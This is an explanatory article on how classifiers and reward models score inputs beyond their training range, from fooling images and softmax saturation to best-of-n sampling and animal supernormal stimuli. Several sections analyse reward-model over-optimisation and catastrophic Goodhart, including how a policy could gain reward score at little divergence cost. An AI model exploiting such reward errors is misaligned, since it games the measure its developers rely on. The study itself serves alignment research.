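# How trained evaluators score extreme and optimised examples

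## What it means to test an evaluator at its extremes

A face classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a number, high if the image shows a face and low if it does not. Engineers train a neural network to do this by giving it many photographs, each labelled as showing a face or not, and adjusting its weights until its numbers match the labels. The trained classifier usually does well on new photographs similar to these. However, training does not settle which of all possible images gets the highest number, or whether a person would see a face in that image.

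In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos and found one unit in it that responded to faces. With a suitable threshold, the unit classified 81.7% of 37,000 test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". They then looked for the image that activated the unit most strongly, first by ranking the test images and then by computing an image from scratch under a limit on its overall intensity. They took both results as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept of a face.

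In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) report a more recent search with a less clear result. They used a model that predicts how strongly each patch of the human cortex responds to what a person sees, and computed images that raise its prediction for the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds more to faces than to other objects. The model predicted −0.020 for random noise, +0.039 for a line drawing of a face, +0.080 for a photograph of a face and +0.339 for the computed image. The comparison uses only one photograph and one drawing, so the fourfold difference between the photograph and the computed image is rough. The computed images contain eye-like regions, nose ridges and jaw outlines in varying arrangements, and the highest-scoring one was not clearly the most face-like. Researchers disagree about what such results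 imply for AI systems that optimise learned human values.

### Evaluators and their training range

The face classifier is an evaluator, a trained model that scores an input for some property. Other examples are a network that predicts how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, and a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of texts and then use to train language models. The target property is what the score is supposed to measure, such as being a face, binding the protein or being a good answer. A reference judge determines how much of that property an input really has. The judge may be a group of people, a laboratory measurement or a stronger model used as a substitute for the truth. The training range is the set of inputs and property values that the training data cover.

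An input can fall outside that range in two ways, which *Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes for materials and molecules. The input itself can be unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, as when a model trained on metals is applied to ceramics. Its property value can also be unfamiliar, as when a material is stiffer than anything in the model's data. Segal and colleagues regard the first kind as often milder than it looks, because the new materials tend to fall among the old ones when described by the features the model uses.

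Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, put numbers on the difference. Their data held 9,024 layered compounds, and the property was formation energy, which is lower for more stable compounds. They trained a neural network of a standard type, end to end, on four different splits of the data:

- With a random split, which leaves neither range, its typical error was 0.063 electronvolts per atom.
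- When the test compounds had host structures absent from training, the error was 0.120.
- When the training energies ran only from −1.7 to 0.1 and the test energies lay outside, it rose to 0.378.
- When structure and energy both changed, it was 0.308.

New property values hurt performance far more than new structures did. The last figure is surprisingly lower than the third. The combined split moves a whole family of compounds into the test set as soon as one member passes the threshold, so the test set probably includes many ordinary energies too, which would explain the lower figure.

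Extreme examples are harder to assess for faces than for energies, because the photographs are labelled only "face" or "not a face", with no degrees. The training data therefore contain no information about what would make one image more face-like than a good portrait. If such an ordering exists, it has to come from the reference judge.

### Two ways to run the test

An evaluator can be tested at its extremes in two ways. In the first, the experimenter obtains a true extreme, an input that has more of the target property than ordinary examples according to the reference judge, and records the evaluator's score for it. The third split above is a test of this kind, with calculated energies as the judge. In the second, the experimenter searches for the evaluator's optimum, the input it scores highest, and the reference judge then rates the result. In practice the result is the best input found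 so far, since such searches can get stuck and nobody can try every image.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show a simple case of the second design. A search for the highest "bell pepper" score in an image classifier ended at a high-frequency pattern, known as a fooling image, that the classifier labelled a bell pepper but in which people recognise nothing. One model in the compound study did better. Besides the end-to-end network, Sugiura and Mizoguchi tested a simple regression on fixed features from networks trained on other data. Its error on the extreme energies was 0.205, and its predictions extended past the training values.

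| Outcome | Score | Target property, according to the judge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Beyond ordinary examples | Beyond ordinary examples | Sugiura and Mizoguchi's regression follows formation energies outside its training range |
| False extreme | Very high | Little | The unrecognisable "bell pepper" shown by Nguyen and colleagues |
| Missed extreme | No higher than ordinary good examples, or lower | A great deal | The end-to-end network in the same materials study keeps its predictions near the training values |

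The two designs find different errors. A search for high scores never reaches the inputs that the evaluator underrates, so it cannot find a missed extreme. A test on extremes built by the experimenter can find many missed extremes, but it will find a false extreme only if somebody thought to make one. An evaluator that passes one test may therefore fail the other badly.

### Score and confidence

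Much confusion in this area comes from mixing up a classifier's raw scores with its confidences. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, which can be any number. It then usually converts these scores into confidences between 0 and 100% using softmax, which takes the exponential of each raw score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials.

Fleuret's lecture *Optimizing inputs* points out that someone 3 metres tall is more certain to be a man than someone 2 metres tall, even though a 3-metre man is wildly improbable. Suppose that men average 178 cm and women 165 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm in both groups and equal numbers of each. The raw score, the logarithm of the odds that a person of height h cm is a man, is then 0.265 × (h − 171.5). At 2 metres the score is 7.6, which gives a confidence of 99.95%. At 3 metres it is 34, and the confidence is practically 100%.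 The score has more than quadrupled while the confidence has hardly changed. Both numbers measure how likely the person is to be a man, not how male the person is.

The confidence p saturates because its slope with respect to the raw score of the leading class is p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) concludes that an input at distance d from the boundary between two classes and one at distance 10d end up with indistinguishable confidences. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) had to pick the best of several image crops, but many of the confidences were too close to 100% to separate them, so it ranked the crops by log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. In an experiment with 1,000 images altered to mislead a classifier, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require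 a Complex Defense* (2019) found that further optimisation kept raising the raw score after the confidence had reached 1.

It is not obvious whether a search should maximise the raw score or the confidence. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) recommends the raw score, because a search can also raise the confidence in "face" by making every other class less likely, without adding anything to the face. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" also tends to raise the score for "impala", sometimes above the hartebeest score, because the two antelopes look alike. Confidence is the better target for an image that shows what sets the hartebeest apart.

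### Gradient ascent on an input

For images, the usual search method is gradient ascent, which resembles training except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. It works as follows, where f(x) is the score of an image x.

1. Start from some image, often random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of f at that image, that is, for every pixel, how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.
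3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score: new x = x + ε × gradient, where ε sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat until the score passes a chosen level or a fixed number of steps is over.

Nothing in these steps keeps the image realistic. According to Fleuret, this is because classifiers learn to tell classes apart, so an input that makes one class as certain as possible may hardly ever occur, like the man of 3 metres. The common remedy is to maximise f(x) − h(x), where h is a penalty on unnatural images and can be as crude as the sum of the squared pixel values. With that penalty, according to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the search tends towards mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour, which still score high but often look unnatural. A stronger remedy is to search only among images that a separate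 generator network can produce. The generator then acts as a prior, a distribution of realistic inputs that keeps the search close to ordinary examples.

Strong priors make the result harder to interpret. If the generator draws mainly realistic things, a face at the end of the search may come more from the generator than from the evaluator. Bladon and Bent gave this as their reason for not using a strong prior. They kept some weaker restraints, including greyscale and a coarse grid. When they allowed colour, the search added fine texture to the face but scored barely higher (0.343 against 0.339).

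### Maximising, best-of-n and tilting

Text can't be adjusted in tiny steps the way an image's pixels can, and even for images, people often want a variety of good items rather than the single best one. Three common methods use a score to produce such a variety. Each can be described as changing a starting distribution p0(x), such as the distribution of a language model's answers to a question.

Maximising a score outright puts all the probability on the highest-scoring item. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. A language model that maximised such a score would produce the same best text over and over.

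Best-of-n sampling draws n items from p0, scores them and keeps the best. Tilting changes the probabilities directly, according to the formula

p(x) ∝ p0(x) · exp(f(x)/β)

in which the sign ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β sets how much the prior counts against the score. Korbak and colleagues show that this formula is the exact solution when one maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p0. That divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved: it is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the factor by which each item's probability has changed.

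*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a small example with three items, A, B and C, which score 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The most common item, A, has the lowest score.

| Method | A | B | C | Average score | Divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.086 | 0 |
| Tilt, β = 10 | 74.5% | 20.2% | 5.4% | 0.089 | 0.0002 |
| Best of 4 | 31.6% | 49.8% | 18.5% | 0.239 | 0.42 |
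| Best of 50 | 0.0% | 7.7% | 92.3% | 0.770 | 2.62 |
| Tilt, β = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 99.0% | 0.812 | 2.91 |
| Outright maximisation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.820 | 3.00 |

A large β leaves the prior almost unchanged, and a small β comes close to outright maximisation. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a method selects for a high score, and it can be measured by the divergence in the last column or by the number n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the divergence and sets a limit on how large it may be.

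Now let C be a false extreme, say a worthless answer that the reward model scores highly. C starts out 15 times rarer than A. The tilt multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(0.804/β), which is 1.08 for β = 10 and about 3,100 for β = 0.1. The prior therefore keeps C rare only while β is large enough, and any method that raises the score far enough returns C almost every time. Over-optimisation means raising the score past the point where the true property stops improving.

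*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes that best-of-n and tilting both re-weight the same starting distribution. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while tilting also uses their size. If C scored 8.2 instead of 0.82, best of 4 would return each item just as often, but C's share under the tilt at β = 10 would rise from 5.4% to 10.6%. An evaluator whose raw scores grow very large outside the training range is therefore a greater risk to tilting than to best-of-n, and an evaluator whose confidences all saturate leaves best-of-n with ties.

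### What the reference judge can get wrong

An input that was chosen for its score from an evaluator is guaranteed to pass if the same evaluator judges it. A second evaluator trained on the same data is only a little better as a judge, because it may have learned the same errors. The judge has to be independent, and every available kind of independent judge has its own weakness.

People disagree about which of two texts is better. Korbak and colleagues collect figures from studies from 2020 to 2022 in which paid annotators compared texts. The annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time, and with the researchers 63% and 77% of the time. For an ordinary pair of texts, averaging over many raters can even out these disagreements. Extreme inputs are harder because they may be unlike anything the raters have seen, and because raters can prefer a text for sounding good.

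Measurements avoid differences of taste, but they are slow and expensive, so usually only a few candidates are tested in the laboratory. A candidate can also rank first because of a lucky measurement error. Computation costs less, but its results may be inaccurate for unusual compounds. The energies in Sugiura and Mizoguchi's study, for example, come from density functional theory, an approximate method of quantum mechanics, so an evaluator that agrees with them may still be wrong about such compounds.

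The cheapest way to test an evaluator is to compare it with a stronger model. Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and used up to 300,000 of its comparisons to train evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They could then measure exactly how far the small models departed from the large one. But the large model is also a trained evaluator with a limited training range, and when both models overrate a bad answer, the experiment counts the small one as correct.

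The right test also depends on the target property. Consider the image that scored +0.339 in Bladon and Bent's search. If the property is looking like a face, people should rate the image, and so far only the two researchers have done so, by inspection. If the property is activating the fusiform face area, which is what the model learned to predict, the test requires a brain scanner, and an odd-looking image might turn out to be a true extreme. Bladon and Bent leave tests with human observers and brain data to future work.

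## What theory predicts outside the training range

Training makes an evaluator's scores match the target property only where there are examples. Elsewhere, the scores depend on the type of model. For example, four common types of model can all closely fit eleven training examples with inputs x = 0, 1, 2, ..., 10 and targets y = x, but their predictions for x = 20 range from 5 to 20.

### Four models of the same data

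- Linear regression fits a line y = ax + b. Here a = 1 and b = 0, so the prediction is 20.
- A forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree splits the inputs at thresholds, such as "x above 9.5", and predicts the average target of the training examples in the same group. An average of numbers up to 10 cannot exceed 10, and neither can the average over all the trees.
- A Gaussian process starts from a default value, here the training mean of 5, and corrects it near each example. With a local kernel the correction fades quickly with the distance d, for instance as exp(−d²/2). At x = 20 the nearest example is 10 away, the factor is about 2 × 10⁻²², and the prediction is 5.
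- A ReLU network consists of units that compute max(0, t), which is zero for a negative t and t itself otherwise. Its output is therefore made of straight pieces. Beyond the last bend it continues along the last slope, which is about 1 here, and reaches about 20.

| Model | Prediction at x = 20 | Input with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 20 | None, the score rises without limit |
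| Forest of decision trees | At most 10 | Every x beyond the last split, all tied |
| Gaussian process, local kernel | 5 | Near x = 10 |
| ReLU network | About 20 | None, if the last slope is positive |

The correct prediction depends on facts that are not in the data. Suppose x is the amount of fertiliser on a field and y is the harvest. If 20 units poison the plants, the line and the ReLU network predict an extreme harvest that does not happen. If the harvest keeps growing, the forest and the Gaussian process underestimate an extreme harvest, and the Gaussian process predicts no more for the best field than for a mediocre one.

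### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A straight-line target makes a ReLU network look better at extrapolating than it generally is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied other targets. For an idealised two-layer ReLU network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps on squared error, they proved that the slope along any direction away from the origin approaches a constant. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In their experiments, ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way, and a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

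Such a network can fit a curve very well inside the training range and still become inaccurate a short way beyond it. If the target is y = x² and the data run from −10 to 10, the slope at x = 10 is 20. A network that continues along that slope predicts 100 + 10 × 20 = 300 at x = 20, where the true value is 400. At x = 100 it predicts 1,900 instead of 10,000.

Xu and colleagues also proved that the continuation is correct when the target is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. The eleven examples above fail the second condition because none of them is negative. In the experiments, errors were much larger when one input dimension had the same value in all the training data, or when some dimensions took values of only one sign. They compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

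Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so the photographs used to train a face classifier hardly vary in the many directions that would make neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The training examples therefore do little to determine the slope of the classifier's score in those directions, but gradient ascent can move the image along any of them.

### The theorem on high confidence

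Straight-line continuation can make a ReLU classifier highly confident on inputs far from its training data, a result that *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) states as a theorem. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, the raw score of each class k is linear, f_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k, where v_k is a vector and a_k a constant. This also holds for networks with convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling.

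The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have the same vector v_k in any region. Then for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 such that the network gives some class a confidence of at least 1 − ε at the input αx. As α grows, the confidence tends to 1. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very mild because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

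The proof follows the input αx outwards from the origin as α increases. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one. There the raw score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, and the lead of the class with the largest v_k·x grows linearly with α. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so that class's probability approaches 1. "Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest v_k·x.

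With two classes and a margin of 0.5α, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5α)). It is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common way of correcting overconfident classifiers, only increases the α needed to reach the same confidence. If the constant is 2, the classifier reaches 99.995% at α = 40. The theorem does not determine which class receives the high confidence, so a face classifier may approach 100% confidence in "face" in one direction and in "not a face" in another.

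Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so images cannot be scaled without limit and the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much scaling is needed in practice by multiplying images of uniform random noise by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The table gives the median factor for normally trained networks and their average confidence on three kinds of unscaled image.

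| Training data | Test images | Smoothed noise | Noise optimised for confidence | Factor for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 9.9 |

Most of the scaled images had impossible pixel values. When Hein and colleagues moved these values back into the permitted range, the classifiers still gave between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images a confidence above 95%. A factor of 28 pushes about 96% of the pixel values to the maximum, so many of the images that the house-number classifier labelled with high confidence must have been almost white.

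Whether confidence grows without limit depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which add up local bumps centred on the training examples much as the Gaussian process above does, assign nearly equal confidence to every class far from those examples. Let A be the largest total difference between the bump weights of two classes, K the number of classes and γ the sharpness of the bumps. If the squared distance to the nearest example is at least (1/γ) · log(A/log(1 + Kε)), the network's confidence in each class is within ε of 1/K. With two classes, A = 10, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, confidence is within one percentage point of 50% at a distance of 2.5 or more.

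### Reversion to a constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports what looks like the opposite behaviour in ordinary deep networks. In tests on eight data sets of images and text, the easier it was for a simple classifier to tell new inputs from the training inputs, the closer the network's outputs came to the best constant guess. This is the single answer that would give the lowest average training error if the network ignored its input. For squared error, it is the mean of the training labels, which would be 5 in the example with eleven points. For a classifier, it is the list of class frequencies.

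Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the later layers. Each layer multiplies its features by a matrix of weights, and after training these matrices respond strongly to only a few directions. The features of training inputs lie mostly along those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs often do not, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's biases, which are built-in constants, determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess. Networks trained to predict a variance predicted a larger one for more distorted images, so a general shrinking of outputs would not explain everything.

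Such a tendency would make an evaluator miss extremes, since it would give an unusual, excellent input an average score. It may partly explain why the end-to-end network's predictions in Sugiura and Mizoguchi's materials study stayed near the training values, though nobody seems to have checked.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Kang and colleagues used blurred, rotated and noisy images, sketches of familiar objects, and product reviews by new customers, all of normal size. Their mathematical analysis also assumes inputs of length 1 or less. Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit. The same network can show both behaviours. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by α multiplies every raw score by α. If an unfamiliar image of length 1 produces a margin of 0.01 between two classes, the confidence is 50.2%, practically the constant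 guess. Multiplying that image by 1,000 raises the margin to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%.

A search can also produce an input of normal size that scores high. In the table above, a digit classifier's average confidence is 46.3% for smoothed noise but 100.0% for similar noise that Hein and colleagues had optimised within a limited distance. Kang and colleagues report a similar exception for digits altered to mislead a classifier. These digits lay further from the training data than normal digits, but the outputs moved away from the constant guess and the features became larger. The researchers suggest that the optimisation had aligned the features with the weights. Reversion to a constant thus applies to inputs that nobody selected for their score, and it gives little protection against optimised ones.

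Kang and colleagues also found an exception without any search. A network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs reverted to the constant guess when the photographs were blurred, but it predicted higher ages the more they were speckled with random bright and dark pixels. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, a heavily speckled photograph is a false extreme, because the speckles raise the predicted age whatever the person's real age.

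### What selection does to an accurate evaluator

Choosing an input because its score is high makes the score misleading, even if the evaluator is equally accurate everywhere. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first two describe what happens to an evaluator at its extremes.

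Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the score is imperfectly correlated with the truth. Suppose the score U is the sum of a true value V and an independent error X, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Then U has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best score among 1,000 candidates is on average about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6. Since V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of a high score on average, so the winner's true value is about 2.3. This is well below both its score and the best true value among the 1,000, which is 3.24 on average. But it is still far above a typical candidate's true value, and it keeps rising as the number of candidates grows.

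The shortfall grows with the standard deviation of the error. In general, the true value makes up a share s_V²/(s_V² + s_X²) of a high score, where s_V and s_X are the standard deviations of the true value and the error. If s_V = 1 and s_X = 3, the share is one tenth, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 examples has a score of about 10.2 and a true value of about 1.0.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as seemingly the easiest to overcome, using Bayes' rule. Here that means halving every score, which corrects the estimates but leaves the same candidate on top. The correction could change the choice only if some candidates' scores were noisier than others and were shrunk more.

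In extremal Goodhart, the search leaves the range in which the score and the truth were correlated. *Embedded Agency* relates the two forms to interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal form harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. To see the difference, suppose that one candidate in 100,000 in the example has a flaw that was absent from the training data, and that candidates with this flaw always have a score of 8 and a true value of 0.

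| Candidates tried | Average best score without the flaw | Winner's average true value without the flaw | Winner's average true value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | Almost 0 |

With 1,000 candidates, the flaw turns up in about 1% of searches, and a test of the selected candidates would probably not reveal it. With a million, it turns up in nearly every search, and a candidate with the flaw is almost always selected. Increasing the optimisation pressure first improves the result and then ruins it. This is called over-optimisation, and experiments with real reward models have measured declines of this kind.

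*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) divides the extremal form into two kinds. In model insufficiency, the model omits factors that dominate once optimisation has gone far enough. For example, a ReLU network trained on x² continues the curve as a straight line outside the training range. In regime change, optimisation creates conditions under which the world itself follows different rules, as when fertiliser becomes poisonous above a certain dose. Fitting the training range more accurately would not fix either problem.

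### Heavy-tailed errors

The calculation with normal errors is reassuring because very large normal errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when very large errors are more common. An error X is heavy-tailed if exp(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. This means that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Normal errors are light-tailed.

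Suppose the error in the example exceeds a large x with probability about 1/(2x²), as in Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, while the true value is still standard normal. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates then typically scores about 27, but its true value averages only about 0.1, compared with 2.3 when the error is normal. With a million candidates, the top score is typically about 850 and the average true value about 0.004. A score of 27 nearly always comes from a very large error, so it gives almost no information about the true value.

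Kwa and colleagues proved the general version for selection by a threshold. They assume that the error is independent of the true value and meets a slightly stricter definition of heavy-tailed, and that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the inputs above it falls back to the population average. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value above the threshold rises without limit.

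Developers of language models usually try to contain such errors with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. With heavy tails the penalty can fail, because a model can gain a great deal of score for very little divergence. Take a small amount of probability c/t and move it to outputs that score above t. This raises the average score by about c or more. The divergence is roughly

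(c/t) · log((c/t)/P(X > t)).

For the heavy-tailed error above, this becomes (c/t) · log(2ct). With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the average score rises by at least 10 while the divergence is about 0.0002. Only one output in 100,000 has changed, so the average true value is almost the same as before. If the scores were normally distributed, the same formula would give about ct/2, which grows with t. Raising the average by 10 would then require a divergence of at least 50.

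The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence grow together under an ordinary penalty, so real improvement is still possible. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were close to normally distributed. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. An optimised text scored higher than the chat model's average, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 while raising the average score by about 0.02. They conclude that these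 models probably have light-tailed errors. However, they tested only two fairly small models, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

Strictly speaking, the scores of a trained evaluator with bounded inputs cannot be heavy-tailed. A model that accepts texts of limited length has a highest score because it has finitely many possible inputs. A ReLU network's score grows at most linearly with the size of its input, so its scores are also bounded when pixel values are. Kwa and colleagues still count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well.

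El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. In the example with the t distribution, selection becomes useless but the winner is no worse than average. Selection does harm only if high scores go together with bad outcomes, for instance because effort spent on raising the score takes away from quality.

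The weakest assumption in the optimistic results is that a reward model's error is independent of the answer's quality. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it, since the size of the error can depend on how good the answer is. Their theorems that light tails guarantee improvement need this assumption, but gains that incur little divergence penalty are possible without it. More recently, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) tries to avoid the assumption with what its subtitle calls an "independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation".

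### Networks with provably low confidence

If the architecture causes high confidence far from the data, changing the training alone can't remove it. Hein and colleagues tried training that penalised confidence on noise images and on the most confidently classified image near each one. The scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When they moved the pixels back into the permitted range, the share of images with confidence above 95% dropped from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to zero for CIFAR-100.

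Kang and colleagues proposed using the reversion to a constant. They trained a network to predict the reward of each possible answer, with +1 for choosing the correct class out of ten, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining. As the images became more distorted, the predictions approached these values and the system declined more often. This works only if the network reverts, which is not guaranteed.

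Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added a component that does provide a guarantee. Alongside the classifier they fitted two density models, which estimate how common an input is. One density, p_in, describes the images of the task, and the other, p_out, describes a large collection of miscellaneous images. With M classes and equal weight for the two densities, the confidence in class y is

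p(y|x) = (p_net(y|x) · p_in(x) + p_out(x)/M) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)),

where p_net is the classifier's usual softmax confidence. Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier is 100% confident. If both densities are equal at x, the final confidence is 55%. If p_in is a hundred times smaller than p_out, it is 10.9%, close to the 10% of a blind guess.

Both densities are mixtures of Gaussian bumps, and Meinke and Hein force the bumps of p_out to be wider. Far from all the data, the wider bumps therefore give a much higher density, whatever the network computes. From this they derive a distance beyond which no class can have a confidence above (1 + ε)/M. They also derive an upper limit on confidence that holds for every image within a given radius of a chosen one, so it applies to inputs found by a search as well as random ones.

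They tested the limit around 200 noise images for each of five data sets, in regions where their method guarantees a confidence of at most 1.1/M. In each region they searched for the image to which each method gave the highest confidence. A search succeeded if that confidence exceeded the median for real test images. It always succeeded against normally trained networks and against networks trained to give low confidence to a large collection of unrelated images. It succeeded in at most 3.5% of cases against the training method of Hein and colleagues, and never against the method with the guarantee. That method was slightly less accurate than normal training, with a test error on CIFAR-10 of 5.8% compared with 5.6%.

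The guarantee covers only inputs far from the training data, so an image close to a real photograph can still be a false extreme. The guarantee also depends on Gaussian mixtures, which are crude models of images. More powerful generative models can also assign high density to inputs far from their data, and Meinke and Hein had no comparable guarantee for them. The method lowers the classifier's confidence but doesn't change how the classes are ranked, so a search that maximises the classifier's raw score bypasses it.

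Low confidence far from the data is also a drawback when the aim is to find true extremes. The density models measure how unusual an image is, whatever the reason. If an image more face-like than any photograph lay far enough from all photographs, this method would give it about the same confidence as random noise.

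## Experiments that build the extreme case first and then score it

To test how an evaluator scores a true extreme, an experimenter needs an input already known to be extreme. The experimenter can exaggerate an ordinary example, as a caricaturist does with a face, or hold the best examples out of the training data and use them for the test. For texts, a stronger model can write answers that are better than those in the training data.

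### Supernormal stimuli

The oldest experiments of this kind used animals as evaluators. The score was how strongly the animal responded, and the ordinary examples were those that it or its ancestors had encountered.

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands than at an accurate three-dimensional model of the parent's head. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy egg with black polka dots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off. Tinbergen called such an object a supernormal stimulus because animals respond to it more strongly than to the real thing.

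Tinbergen's needle and dummy egg exaggerate a cue that normally accompanies a property, but they lack the property itself. The needle has more contrast than a bill but never feeds a chick, and the dummy egg will never hatch. Both are therefore false extremes by the standard of feeding or hatching. Any extreme example that an experimenter builds by exaggerating one visible feature may have the same problem.

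Responses do not always keep rising as a stimulus becomes more extreme. Herring gulls choosing between two grey dummy eggs consistently took the lighter one, but they did not reliably prefer a white dummy to darker ones. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, cite this as the only exception to a regular trend.

### Peak shift

Nobody knows exactly which examples shaped a wild animal's response, but in a 1959 experiment Hanson controlled them. He rewarded pigeons for responding to light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm), but not for responding to a second wavelength. When he then tested a range of colours, the pigeons responded most strongly to a wavelength slightly beyond 550 nm, on the side away from the unrewarded one. This is called peak shift, and Livesey and McLaren (2009) describe it as a widely and consistently reported result in animal learning.

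The traditional explanation, which goes back to the psychologists Spence and Hull, uses two overlapping curves. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded colour and fades on both sides. The lack of reward creates a weaker tendency not to respond, centred on the unrewarded colour. The response is the first tendency minus the second. Suppose both curves are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 15 nm, the unrewarded colour is 560 nm, and the second curve is half as high as the first.

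| Wavelength | Tendency to respond | Tendency not to respond | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 nm | 0.411 | 0.068 | 0.343 |
| 540 nm | 0.801 | 0.206 | 0.595 |
| 545 nm | 0.946 | 0.303 | 0.643 |
| 550 nm (rewarded) | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 560 nm (unrewarded) | 0.801 | 0.500 | 0.301 |

The difference is largest at about 545 nm, where it is 7% higher than at the rewarded colour, 550 nm. The first curve is almost flat near its top, so moving from 550 to 545 nm lowers it by only 0.054. The second curve is steep there, and the same move lowers it by 0.097.

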